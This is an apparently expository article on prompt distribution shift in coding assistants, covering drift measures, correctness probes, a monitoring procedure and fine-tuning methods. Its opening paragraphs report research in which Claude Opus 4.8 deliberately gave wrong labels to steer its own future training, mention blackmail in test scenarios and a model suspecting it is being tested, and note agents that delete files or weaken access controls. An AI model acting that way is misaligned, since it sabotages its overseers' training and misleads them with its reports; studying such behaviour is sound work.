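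Some Claude models also let their values distort their work. The researchers asked them to label whether another model had followed its operator's instructions, and said that Anthropic would use the label to train future models out of refusing. The correct label was always that the model had not complied. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time, though it could have declined the task without being dishonest. When the prompt reversed the consequences of the two labels, the error rate fell to 3.3%. Training a model to reason about ethics might prevent blackmail but also encourage this kind of interference, a possibility Lynch and colleagues did not test.

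These rates do not estimate how often models misbehave in real use. The team searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined them on particular models, which may make those models look worse than others. Even zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. In 12 of its 20 runs in the laboratory scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro said it might be in a test, so its behaviour there may not match its behaviour in real use.

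### From dilemmas to ordinary coding

Anthropic has more access to Claude than any outside group, which made these training experiments possible. It also trained the models, wrote the constitution, built the tests and had an interest in showing that its remedies worked. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other companies' models may respond differently and that the tests cover only some of the ways an agent could do harm.

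The larger problem for coding is that few programming tasks involve blackmail or fraud. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) addresses a more ordinary danger, in which an agent completes a harmless request but deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls along the way. These tasks offer no incentive to misbehave, and the agent may not detect its mistake, so training on ethical dilemmas might not help. The most common complaint in Tang and colleagues' coding sessions was that the agent had broken an explicit constraint set by the developer. Anthropic's three honeypots don't measure either problem.

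## Detecting the mismatch

A team that runs a coding assistant can look for a change in the requests as a whole by comparing a batch of deployment prompts with the training prompts. It would also like to flag individual requests on which the model is likely to fail, before a developer relies on the answer. Researchers have mostly tested batch comparisons on general text, and signals for flagging individual requests on benchmark problems, so how well either method works on developers' requests is uncertain.

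### MAUVE and the delta-score

*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) introduced a measure for comparing machine-written text with human text, but it works on any two collections. To apply it to prompts, a team uses a language model to convert each prompt into an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of similar texts. The team then clusters the vectors from the fine-tuning and deployment prompts together and calculates what share of each set falls into each cluster.

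Let $P$ be the resulting distribution for training prompts and $Q$ the one for deployment prompts. The KL divergence between them can be infinite if only one set has prompts in some cluster, so the method compares each distribution with a mixture of the two, $R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$, and computes a pair of numbers:

$$\Big(e^{-c\,D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda)},\;\; e^{-c\,D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,R_\lambda)}\Big)$$

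Here $c$ is a positive scaling constant. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the pairs trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. The score is 1 if the two sets are spread over the clusters identically and close to 0 if they barely overlap.

The MAUVE score depends heavily on $c$. In the earlier invented example, full prompts made up 90% of training prompts but only 12% of deployment prompts, and the rest were terse. If each type forms one cluster, MAUVE is about 0.80 with $c=1$ and 0.10 with $c=5$. A score therefore means little unless the team also computes it, with the same settings, for two random samples of the same data.

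The changes MAUVE detects depend on its clusters. According to *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022), the clusters respond to changes in syntax and coherence but not to several surface-level changes. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) adds that an uninformative embedding makes the measure much less useful. MAUVE should therefore detect a move from writing new code to debugging. It may not detect careless typing, but this probably matters little, since casual wording had little effect in RealSWE. It is less clear whether MAUVE would detect the absence of one sentence about the desired behaviour, which lowered performance by 8 points in RealSWE.

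MAUVE gives the same score if the training and deployment prompts are swapped, so a new kind of request that training never covered can lower it as much as a kind of training prompt that no developer sends. The first is a coverage problem and the second is mostly wasted training. To tell them apart, the team needs the cluster counts as well as the score.

The delta-score has a direction. It comes from Seegmiller and Preum (2023), in *Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings*, and it starts from the "depth" of a prompt, which is 2 minus the prompt's average cosine distance from the training prompts. Typical prompts are deep and outliers are shallow. The score compares a random training prompt $X$ with a random deployment prompt $Y$:

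$$\Delta=\Pr\big[D(X)\le D(Y)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the depth. $\Delta$ is 0.5 if the two sets match and falls as deployment prompts become outliers among the training prompts.

This measure can miss a shift because it reduces each prompt to a single number. With cosine distance, depth ranks prompts by how closely their embeddings align with the average training embedding. Requests about databases and requests about graphics can be equally far from that average, so replacing one with the other might leave the score unchanged. The score would also be 0.5 if half the deployment prompts were more typical than every training prompt and the other half were less typical than every one.

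Seegmiller and Preum recommend samples of 500 texts. In their test on a human-written dataset and a synthetic imitation of it, the score for the full sets was 0.412, and estimates from 500 texts on each side had a standard deviation of 0.009. They also found that five methods of generating synthetic data all produced text measurably different from the human originals. None of the texts were code, but many coding models learn from synthetic instructions, which would be worth comparing with human-written ones in the same way.

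In its formula for testing significance, the 2023 paper gives the variance of the score as $1/m+1/n$ for samples of $m$ and $n$ texts, but the standard result for this kind of rank test is one-twelfth of that. With 1,000 texts on each side, the standard deviation is 0.045 under the printed formula and 0.013 under the standard one. In LENS, which used samples of this size, the scores of random splits had a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the smaller value seems right. A team that used the printed formula would dismiss many real shifts as noise.

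### Perplexity and n-gram overlap

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. For LENS, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned a model on one population and measured its perplexity on prompts from another.

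N-gram overlap counts shared sequences of words. LENS uses BLEU, a score from machine translation that combines the overlap for sequences of one to four tokens and penalises differences in length. "Fix the failing login test" and "repair the broken login test" ask for the same thing but share only three of their five words, one of their four word pairs and nothing longer. Two opposite requests about the same pasted log would overlap almost completely. The measure is therefore best at finding templates and near-duplicates, including test prompts that have leaked into training data.

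The next table gives the average of each measure in LENS. Higher perplexity indicates more shift, as do lower values of the other three measures.

| Measure | Random splits | Time | User groups | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Delta-score | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Perplexity | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| BLEU | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.16 |

The perplexity figures must be on a transformed scale, because perplexity can't be below 1. Perplexity hardly differed between random splits and time splits, and was slightly lower for user groups than for random splits. It was about twice as high for places, but varied so much across pairs of places that the average is not very informative.

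Seegmiller and Preum suspect that pretraining is responsible. A model pretrained on a large part of the internet can predict a prompt from Tokyo about as well as one from California, whichever it was fine-tuned on. There are two other likely reasons. First, SFT normally trains a model to predict responses rather than prompts, so if the team followed that practice, the fine-tuned models learned little about which prompts were typical. Second, perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can miss a change in the proportions of different kinds of prompts. If terse prompts are as predictable as full ones, perplexity stays the same when the share of terse prompts rises from 10% to 88%.

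A different problem with embedding-based measures is that their results can depend on which model supplies the embeddings. Seegmiller and Preum computed embeddings by averaging the last-layer activations of the model being tested. On the same time-split prompts, the average delta-score was 0.50 with Llama-3-8B's embeddings, which implies almost no shift, but 0.42 and 0.40 with those of the two Qwen models. A team that replaces its model should therefore keep an old embedding model for monitoring or recompute the baseline.

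### Distance and damage

A large distance between prompts does not necessarily mean a large loss. In LENS, user groups were closer on MAUVE than time periods but had about twice the loss rate, though how the oracles were built may explain part of that. Distance and loss can diverge even in a perfectly run experiment, because no distance between prompts measures how well the model handles each type of request.

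Perplexity-like measures become more informative when the text stays fixed and the model changes. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on Open-dCoder, a small masked diffusion model for code with 0.5 billion parameters, which fills in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. They fine-tuned one version with the standard objective and another with a "corrective" objective that also trains the model to repair wrong tokens, both on the same public code SFT corpus.

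They then hid between 15% and 70% of the tokens in various texts, with the same gaps for all three models, and measured how well each model restored them. The table shows the loss per hidden token and, for comparison, how often the models' own programs passed the benchmark's tests.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | Standard | Corrective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on unseen text from the SFT corpus | 1.341 | 1.097 | 1.072 |
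| Loss on HumanEval solutions | 0.771 | 0.785 | 0.808 |
| Loss on MBPP solutions | 0.834 | 0.845 | 0.886 |
| HumanEval pass@1 | 19% | 19% | 22% |
| MBPP pass@1 | 15.7% | 10.6% | 13.1% |

Both fine-tuned models moved towards the SFT corpus and away from the benchmark solutions, and both did worse on MBPP, but the movement doesn't explain the decline well. The corrective model moved almost five times as far from the MBPP solutions as the standard model but lost only half as many points. It also moved away from the HumanEval solutions while its HumanEval score improved. The team calls the shift mild and treats it as at most a contributing factor.

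The loss therefore showed which way fine-tuning had moved the models but did not predict which model would do worse. The test also uses programs rather than requests, so it is closer to measuring response shift than prompt shift. Neither model was preference-trained.

### Flagging a single request

Even a perfect measure of distance between batches would not show which request will go wrong next. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, looked inside the model for signs that its code was wrong. They had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write up to ten programs for each benchmark problem, then asked each model to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether each of its programs was correct. The answers were poor. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, Qwen3-Coder answered "Yes" for about 72% of its programs, but only 40% passed the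 tests.

The team compared six signals that don't require running the program:

- Confidence is the probability the model gives to "Yes".
- The probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations just before it answers.
- LAT finds the direction in those activations that best separates passing from failing programs.
- The value probe uses only six dimensions of the activations. The team found them by copying activations from one program's run into another's and training for the combination that carried the answer across.
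- Counterfactual simulation copies the same six dimensions into runs on 16 other programs and measures how strongly the answers change.
- EigenScore measures how much the activations vary across several programs for the same problem.

The table reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct program scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. The first two columns cover Python, C++ and Java. The value before the arrow is for programs in the language used to train the predictor, and the value after it is for programs in another of the three. In the last two columns, all predictors are tested on BigCodeBench. The value before the arrow is for predictors trained on BigCodeBench, and the value after it is for predictors trained on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems.

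| Signal | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, new language | Qwen3-Coder, new benchmark | gpt-oss, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.65 → 0.65 | 0.65 → 0.65 |
| Probe | 0.88 → 0.79 | 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.58 |
| LAT | 0.81 → 0.80 | 0.76 → 0.67 | 0.59 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.62 |
| Value probe | 0.86 → 0.81 | 0.85 → 0.67 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 0.65 → 0.64 |
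| Counterfactual simulation | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.82 → 0.71 | 0.64 → 0.64 | 0.65 → 0.65 |

Testing whether a predictor transfers requires a fixed test benchmark, because scores also fall when the benchmark is harder. Qwen3-Coder's confidence scored 0.82 on LiveCodeBench and 0.65 on BigCodeBench. Confidence needs no labelled training examples, so this drop reflects a harder benchmark rather than a failure to transfer.

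In a familiar language, trained signals were better than confidence, but they lost much of that lead in a new one. Three of them stayed about 0.05 ahead of confidence for Qwen3-Coder, but none was significantly ahead for gpt-oss. EigenScore, which rates problems instead of programs, was no better than guessing for Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench (0.50), where average confidence reached 0.88.

It was harder to predict whether the model's own "Yes" or "No" was right. With Qwen3-Coder, the trained predictors scored between 0.45 and 0.49 when transferred from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, slightly worse than guessing. The value probe held up better when only the language changed, falling from 0.76 to 0.73 while the ordinary probe fell from 0.76 to 0.67, but the value probe had no such advantage with gpt-oss.

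Campos and colleagues also found that most of the signals' success came from recognising hard problems. When they compared only programs written for the same problem in a new language, AUROC for program correctness was between 0.58 and 0.64, so the signals are poor at choosing the best of several answers. This matters less for flagging requests. A probe that used Qwen3-Coder's activations after the problem statement, before any code was written, scored 0.89 in familiar languages and 0.76 in new ones, close to the 0.89 and 0.78 of a probe that could use the finished program. For gpt-oss, the early probe was clearly worse in familiar languages (0.72 compared with 0.85).

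An assistant could use such a score to decide which requests deserve extra tests or a stronger model. AUROC measures only ranking, so a fixed threshold may start to flag too many or too few requests even if the ranking stays good. The benchmark problems are also fully specified, so they don't test whether the score detects misunderstood requests. The agent that built endless scrolling instead of pagination could have been rightly confident that its program ran.

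### A monitoring procedure

The following procedure for a coding assistant combines these methods, but no published study appears to have tested it as a whole.

Each week, the team randomly samples sessions, perhaps 1,000, from users who have consented. It records everything the model received, including the system message, tool descriptions and attached code, and checks whether a few heavy users dominate the sample. It then sorts the requests by programming language and by type, such as debugging, explaining code and version control. *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of toxicity moderation, criticises monitoring that treats drift as a single property of all inputs, and separately examines the inputs where errors do most harm. For a coding assistant, a small rise in requests to change a production database may matter more than a large rise in requests for explanations.

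For each group, the team computes MAUVE or the delta-score against the training prompts, and computes the same measure for random splits of the training prompts. It also reads some of the outliers. Seegmiller and Preum, for example, read pairs taken from the deepest 10% of training prompts and the shallowest 10% of new ones.

A large distance is a reason to investigate but not to retrain, since, as *DriftGuard* notes, inputs can drift without any loss of performance. The alarm should depend on whether the assistant's work succeeds. Reviewing every session would cost too much, and a judging model makes mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two. In its simplest form, their estimate of the failure rate is

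$$\hat R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde\ell_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\ell_i-\tilde\ell_i\big)$$

The first term is the share of $N$ unreviewed sessions that the judging model labels as failures ($\tilde\ell_j=1$). The second term corrects the bias in that share using $n$ sessions that people have also reviewed, where $\ell_i=1$ if the reviewers found a failure.

Suppose the judge finds failures in 20% of 2,000 sessions. In another 100 sessions, reviewers find 28 failures and the judge finds 18. The estimate is 20% + 28% − 18% = 30%. If the judge and the reviewers disagree about 14 of those 100 sessions, the standard error is about 3.7 points, compared with 4.5 points from the reviews alone. A poor judge does not bias the estimate, but it makes the reduction in standard error smaller, and in this simple form it can make the estimate noisier than the reviews alone. The full method can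 give the judge's labels less weight.

The team also needs a baseline, a tolerance and a limit on false alarms. If 20% of 1,000 reviewed sessions failed when the assistant was working normally, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the true rate below 24.3% with 97.5% confidence. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm sounds when the lower confidence bound on the current failure rate exceeds 29.3%, so one week's estimate of 30% would not be enough to trigger it. The lower bound is built to hold across all weekly checks together with 97.5% confidence, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5% however long the monitoring runs. A team that monitors ten groups separately can allow each group a 0.5% chance of a false alarm and keep the same overall limit.

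This guarantee applies to the average failure rate since monitoring began, so the alarm is slow to respond after a long stable period. If the rate is 20% for 20 weeks and then jumps to 40%, the average first exceeds 25% in the seventh week after the jump, even with perfect data. Restarting the monitor at each release would shorten the delay, but each restart would add a new 5% chance of a false alarm.

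When the alarm goes off, the distances between deployment prompts and training prompts help identify the cause. If failures have risen most among requests unlike the training prompts, new training data may help. If failures have risen but the prompts look the same, the cause is more likely a changed library, stricter standards among developers or a fault in the harness.

### Delayed labels and private code

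Some failures, such as a patch that doesn't compile, appear within seconds. Others take weeks, as do some useful signs of success. Cursor, for example, tracks whether an edit stays in the codebase. The labels that arrive first are therefore not a random sample. If 10% of sessions fail at once and another 15% are found to have failed within a month, the latest week will always look better than earlier ones. The team can avoid this by comparing all weeks at the same age, such as 30 days after the session, and treating figures calculated sooner as provisional. Alarms for slow failures will then be at least a month late.

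The reviewed sessions must also be a random sample of the week's sessions. If reviewers see only sessions that users complained about, the correction in the formula is wrong for the rest. A team that reviews a larger share of the requests flagged as risky has to give each of them correspondingly less weight.

Developers' prompts can contain unreleased code, customer data and passwords. For LENS, Seegmiller and Preum used a version of WildChat that excludes messages in which the dataset's creators detected personal information. Discarding whole messages could distort a sample of coding requests, because debugging requests commonly include logs and configuration files, which often contain names or credentials. Replacing only the sensitive strings with placeholders would keep more of those requests.

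MAUVE needs only the number of prompts in each cluster. A customer's own machines could compute the embeddings, assign each prompt to a cluster fixed in advance and send back the counts. With fixed clusters, a new kind of request ends up in the nearest old cluster, so the machines should also count the prompts that are far from all of them. Very small counts might still reveal what a customer is working on, so the team can merge them. Counts can't replace the labelled check, because someone still has to read sessions for that. Companies that permit this may send different requests from those that refuse.

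## Reducing the mismatch before release

If monitoring shows that an assistant fails on requests unlike its training prompts, developers can train the next version on more of those requests. Most published methods instead keep the same prompts and change the responses or how the model learns from them.

| Change | Gap it addresses | Evidence on code |
|---|---|---|
| Pick SFT responses that the base model finds likely | Response shift in SFT | Benchmark problems |
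| Run extra SFT on preferred responses | Response shift before preference training | No separate test of how it affects the later training |
| Replace the dataset's responses with the model's own | Response shift in preference training | Benchmark problems |
| Use a robust objective | Mainly response shift | None, only chat and summaries |
| Build prompts from real or shortened requests | Prompt shift | Related tasks, such as predicting what a developer wants |

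### Choosing responses that suit the model

Public SFT datasets often reuse each other's prompts, so a developer may have several good responses to the same one. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, propose training each model on the response it already finds most probable. For a prompt $x$ with a set of candidate responses $\mathcal{R}(x)$, their method, GRAPE, selects

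$$y^*(x)=\arg\max_{y\in\mathcal{R}(x)}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model before SFT. Calculating each candidate's probability takes one forward pass through this model, and ordinary SFT on the selected responses follows. The reasoning is that SFT uses far less data than pretraining, so unfamiliar responses may distort the model's knowledge more than they add to it.

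As written, the formula favours short responses because every extra token lowers the sum. Suppose a base model gives each token of a 100-token program a probability of 0.8 and each token of a 60-token program a probability of 0.7. The summed log-probabilities are about −22.3 and −21.4, so the shorter program scores higher even though its tokens are less predictable. Comparing the average per token would remove this preference.

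For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used about 80,800 prompts on coding, maths and logic. Six other models wrote additional responses, and the team discarded those with wrong answers. The team then trained four base models on the selected responses and on three alternatives: the dataset's original responses, responses from the strongest of the six models (Llama-3.1-405B), and three times as many responses chosen at random. The table shows average scores across HumanEval, MBPP and a set of LeetCode problems.

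| Base model | Original | Strongest model's | Random, triple the data | Most probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 37.3% | 34.5% | 38.1% | 40.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.4% | 43.9% | 38.2% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.1% | 26.7% | 30.7% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1% | 59.4% | 62.3% | 65.7% |

The most probable responses gave the best average for every model. The largest gain the paper highlights is 17.3 points over the tripled data, for Qwen2.5-7B, but that figure includes maths benchmarks. On code alone, the gain was 3.4 points.

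A second experiment had a fairer control, the same number of responses chosen at random. It used 350,400 prompts from the training data of two open model families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. On the LeetCode problems, choosing the most probable response instead of a random one raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 13.3% to 19.4% and Mistral-7B's from 11.1% to 18.3%, but Qwen2.5-7B's only from 43.3% to 44.4%. Qwen scored higher, 46.6%, with the original SFT responses to the same prompts. The method may help less with a model that already codes well.

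Fine-tuning a model on its own responses can work less well than using the original SFT data, even though the model assigns them high probability. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each base model, used it to generate solutions, and trained a fresh base model on those solutions. The average score over code and maths was lower than with the original data for all three models tested, falling from 36.8% to 29.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of variety. GRAPE seems to work because its candidates come from other, mostly stronger models, so even the most probable one can teach the model something.

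GRAPE changes only the responses, so it doesn't address missing prompt types. It can make prompt shift worse if it uses only existing data, as in the second experiment, where the team kept only prompts with at least two different responses. That filter would drop an unusual developer request that appears in one dataset with one answer. Generating more candidate responses avoids this. Zhang and colleagues tested this on chat by having a single model write ten responses per prompt, and selecting among those also worked.

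### Moving the model or the responses

A developer whose ranked pairs come from other models can reduce response shift before preference training in two ways. They can run extra SFT on the preferred responses, so that the model's own responses become more like them, or they can have the model answer the same prompts and rank its answers to make new pairs. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) compared six settings, with and without the extra SFT for each of three kinds of pair: the dataset's own, the best and worst of six responses from the model, and two of those six picked at random.

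Two instruction-tuned models were trained on two chat datasets, Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback. A stronger model wrote the responses in Magpie-Air, while those in UltraFeedback came from a mix of models and were generally worse than what the two models could already produce. The next table shows average reward-model scores on held-out prompts, where higher is better.

| Training | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback |
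|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1519 | 0.1598 | 0.1293 | 0.1349 |
| Extra SFT only | 0.1649 | 0.1633 | 0.1219 | 0.1258 |
| DPO, dataset's pairs | 0.1903 | 0.1783 | 0.1452 | 0.1381 |
| DPO, own best and worst | 0.1761 | 0.1820 | 0.1491 | 0.1484 |
| DPO, own random pair | 0.1804 | 0.1810 | 0.1485 | 0.1458 |
| Extra SFT, then DPO, dataset's pairs | 0.1943 | 0.1901 | 0.1443 | 0.1417 |
| Extra SFT, then DPO, own best and worst | 0.1904 | 0.1891 | 0.1452 | 0.1480 |
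| Extra SFT, then DPO, own random pair | 0.1907 | 0.1883 | 0.1436 | 0.1454 |

Extra SFT improved the result of DPO in all six comparisons on Magpie-Air and worsened it in five of six on UltraFeedback, although two of those losses were tiny. The quality of the responses seems to matter more than how far they are from what the model would write. For Llama on Magpie-Air, extra SFT added 0.004 when DPO used the dataset's pairs and at least 0.010 when it used the model's own. If extra SFT worked mainly by bringing the model closer to the dataset's responses, it should have helped most with the dataset's pairs and hardly at all with the model's own, so the model was probably just learning from better answers.

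In one result, extra SFT does seem to bridge the mismatch. SFT on UltraFeedback made Mistral worse, but after DPO on the dataset's pairs the model scored 0.1417, compared with 0.1381 without the extra SFT.

Replacing the responses helped both models on UltraFeedback, but on Magpie-Air Llama lost the benefit of a stronger model's answers. The UltraFeedback gain may be partly an artefact, because the reward model that ranked the replacements also scored the final results, whereas GPT-4 had ranked the original pairs. Each number is also the best result from nine hyperparameter settings, each trained once. The held-out prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of prompt shift.

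Matrenok and colleagues tested only one of the six settings on code. They ran SFT on reference solutions to 2,641 LeetCode problems, used Llama to generate 20 programs per problem, and ranked ten random pairs by the share of tests passed. The table gives the average share of tests passed on each half of the held-out problems. They used one half, the validation set, to choose hyperparameters.

| Stage | Validation half | Test half |
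|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 20.6% | 20.9% |
| SFT on correct solutions | 21.5% | 18.8% |
| SFT, then DPO | 31.7% | 30.2% |
| SFT, then QRPO | 31.6% | 32.7% |

SFT alone raised one score and lowered the other, so it probably had little effect. DPO then added more than ten points on both halves. This agrees with Miao and colleagues' results from a model's own programs, though iterative DPO did worse than SFT in Xu and colleagues' coding experiments. A program that fails one test in a hundred still scores 99% here, so the gain in fully correct programs could be smaller. The experiment had no run that skipped SFT and none that used other models' programs, so it can't show whether SFT or the use of the model's own programs was necessary.

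QRPO, the paper's own method, learns from a score for each response instead of from a comparison. The score $R_q$ is the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that earn no higher reward. Training then moves $\beta\,h_\theta(x,y)$, the scaled log-ratio from DPO, towards

$$R_q(x,y)-\beta\log Z,\qquad Z=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

With $\beta=0.1$, QRPO's target probability for a response at least as good as all the reference model's responses is about ten times the reference probability, and for a median response it is about one-fifteenth. DPO sets no such limits when labels are consistent, so QRPO might shift less probability to unseen programs than DPO does. The coding scores are inconclusive on this, because QRPO leads DPO on the test half but not on the validation half.

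### A robust objective

A developer can also keep all the responses and change how much each example counts. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that some training responses come from a target distribution of responses people prefer, and the rest from other sources such as language models. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over this mixture, whereas distributionally robust optimisation minimises the highest average loss across all distributions within a chosen KL divergence of the training data. In effect, it weights each example in proportion to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss, so training concentrates on the examples the model handles worst.

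The danger is that mislabelled examples also have high losses. The team's method, DoRA, therefore multiplies each loss by a calibration factor $\tilde h$:

$$\min_\theta\;\lambda\log\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde h(z)\,\ell(\theta,z)}{\lambda}\right)\right],\qquad \tilde h(z)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\gamma_i}{a_i}\cdot\frac{c_i}{1-c_i}$$

An example $z$ consists of a prompt and $n$ responses, $P$ is the training distribution, and $\ell$ can be the DPO loss or another preference loss. A larger $\lambda$ brings the objective closer to the ordinary average. The second formula estimates how well the responses match the target. A small classifier gives the probability $c_i$ that response $i$ came from the target distribution, $a_i$ is the share of the mixture that comes from that response's source, and $\gamma_i$ corrects for the sizes of the classifier's two training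 sets. When the two sets are the same size, $c_i=0.8$ gives a ratio of 4, and $c_i=0.2$ gives 0.25. In practice, the team adds $1/n$ to each denominator to keep the weights bounded.

Suppose three examples have losses of 0.5, 1 and 3, and $\lambda=1$. Ordinary training weights them equally, while plain robust training gives the third 82% of the total weight. With calibration factors of 1, 1 and 0.2, the third example's share falls to 8%.

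All of this depends on the classifier, which Zhu and colleagues trained by labelling the preferred response in each pair as the target and the other as off-target. It therefore learns what preferred responses look like, whatever their source. That may be good enough for chat, but a small text classifier would probably struggle to tell a correct program from one with a subtle bug. Running the tests would usually be a better check.

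The experiments covered dialogue, summaries and general instructions, but no code. In the main test, the team added two machine-written responses to each prompt and used GPT-4o to compare the trained models' answers with reference answers. DoRA raised the win rate in 11 of 12 comparisons, typically by about two points. The next table shows results for DoRA's two parts separately on Mistral-7B, using a version of DPO for ranked lists and two other ranking losses, RRHF and LIRE.

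| Loss and task | Ordinary training | Robust objective only | Calibration only | Both (DoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, dialogue | 75.0% | 76.0% | 74.5% | 78.0% |
| DPO, summaries | 53.3% | 54.0% | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| RRHF, dialogue | 76.5% | 77.0% | 80.5% | 79.8% |
| RRHF, summaries | 70.0% | 52.8% | 48.3% | 72.0% |
| LIRE, dialogue | 72.8% | 65.0% | 80.8% | 84.0% |
| LIRE, summaries | 82.5% | 70.0% | 78.3% | 81.0% |

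The robust objective on its own lowered average performance in three of the six cases, by as much as 17 points. Adding calibration mostly prevented this, but the RRHF results on summaries are strange: the robust objective and calibration each lowered performance by at least 17 points when used alone, yet together they raised it by two. Some of these runs may have been unstable, in which case the smaller gains in the table are also uncertain.

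Because the objective weights whole examples, it could in principle also help with rare prompts, giving more weight to the few terse prompts in the training set if their losses were high. In the earlier invented example, 88% of deployment prompts and 10% of training prompts are terse, so the KL divergence of the deployment mix from the training mix is 1.67. A guarantee for deployment would need to cover every distribution within that divergence of the training mix, including many that no group of developers would ever produce. Preparing for all of them is likely to reduce performance on the actual deployment mix. If the training set has no terse prompts, the divergence is infinite and no finite limit is enough.

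### Real and simulated developers

Adding suitable prompts is more direct. If terse prompts made up half of the invented training set instead of 10%, their importance weight would fall from 8.8 to 1.76, and the effective sample size of 1,000 examples would rise from 129 to 634. This assumes that the added prompts resemble what developers write. Real requests are the safest source, but they are scarce and often private, so model developers commonly use language models to imitate them.

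Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development*, compared real and simulated records of developers' actions, not typed requests. They recorded 1,246 professional developers at work over three days and had a language model invent a matching record for each real one. About 40% of the actions in the real records were cursor movements or text selections, and developers also opened irrelevant files and undid edits. The simulated developers mostly went straight to the right place and made the change.

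The team then trained three small models to predict a developer's intent from a record of recent actions. A judging model assessed whether each prediction matched the intent that a language model had inferred from the record and experts had reviewed.

| Training data | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4-9B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.53% | 2.24% | 1.84% |
| Simulated | 1.97% | 1.65% | 1.32% |
| Real | 5.84% | 4.93% | 3.76% |
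| Simulated, then real | 7.63% | 6.52% | 5.21% |

Training on real data at least doubled every score, while training on simulated data alone lowered them. All the scores were low, so the differences amount to few examples. Out of 759 test cases, Qwen got about 19 right before training, 15 after simulated data, 44 after real data and 58 after both. Using both also meant more training, which may explain part of the lead over real data alone. The intent descriptions in the real training examples were written by the same process as the test answers, so some of the advantage of real data could come from learning how to phrase the answer.

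Even so, it is sensible to try using plentiful simulated data first and then a smaller amount of real data for coding requests. Li and colleagues can't publish their records because their agreements with the developers don't allow it, so other teams would have to collect their own.

Simulated requests may be more realistic when each simulator starts from a real person's session. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), 16 users of coding agents judged simulators built from their own recordings. They marked 49% of the replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them. Five users found the simulator more formal or wordier than they were, so even with a real example to copy, a model can still produce the tidiness that ByteDance tried to remove from Seed-Coder's instructions. Baumann and colleagues propose using SWE-chat to train user simulators for testing agents, and these simulators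 could also write training prompts.

Systems that generate coding tasks in bulk imitate users more loosely. In *SWE-Hub* (2026), a language model receives a bug, the error output and the failing tests, and describes the problem as a user would, with real GitHub issues as examples of style. The model also provides a script that reproduces the bug. Developers rarely include reproduction steps when they message an agent, so these prompts are closer to issue reports. The instructions in *CLI-Gym* (2026) call for a plain request for help with no analysis of the cause, but the request still mentions the failing unit tests, which a developer who has only noticed that a page looks wrong couldn't identify.

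### Shortening full requests

Developers could also make training data by starting with complete requests and removing information. Kim and colleagues used a similar procedure to test models. They instructed the rewriting model to use casual, mostly imperative wording and to replace hesitant phrases with confident ones. For training, removing content probably matters more than changing the style, as it did in the RealSWE tests.

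Shortening a prompt while keeping its tests can make the preference labels unreliable. If the tests accept only one of several reasonable readings of the shorter prompt, preference pairs based on them would teach the model to favour that reading. A developer could keep only the shortened prompts whose missing details are clear from the project, or train the model to ask for missing details.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a separate model to ask the user for missing information and left the coding agent unchanged. They had a language model remove information from GitHub issues, then used 3,000 of the shortened issues to teach Qwen3-8B to write questions about what was missing. RL on another 1,000 issues rewarded questions that were specific to the issue, not already answered by the shortened version, answerable from the full version, and about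 information linked to success. They tested the model on 250 shortened issues from SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-5 playing the user and answering from the full text.

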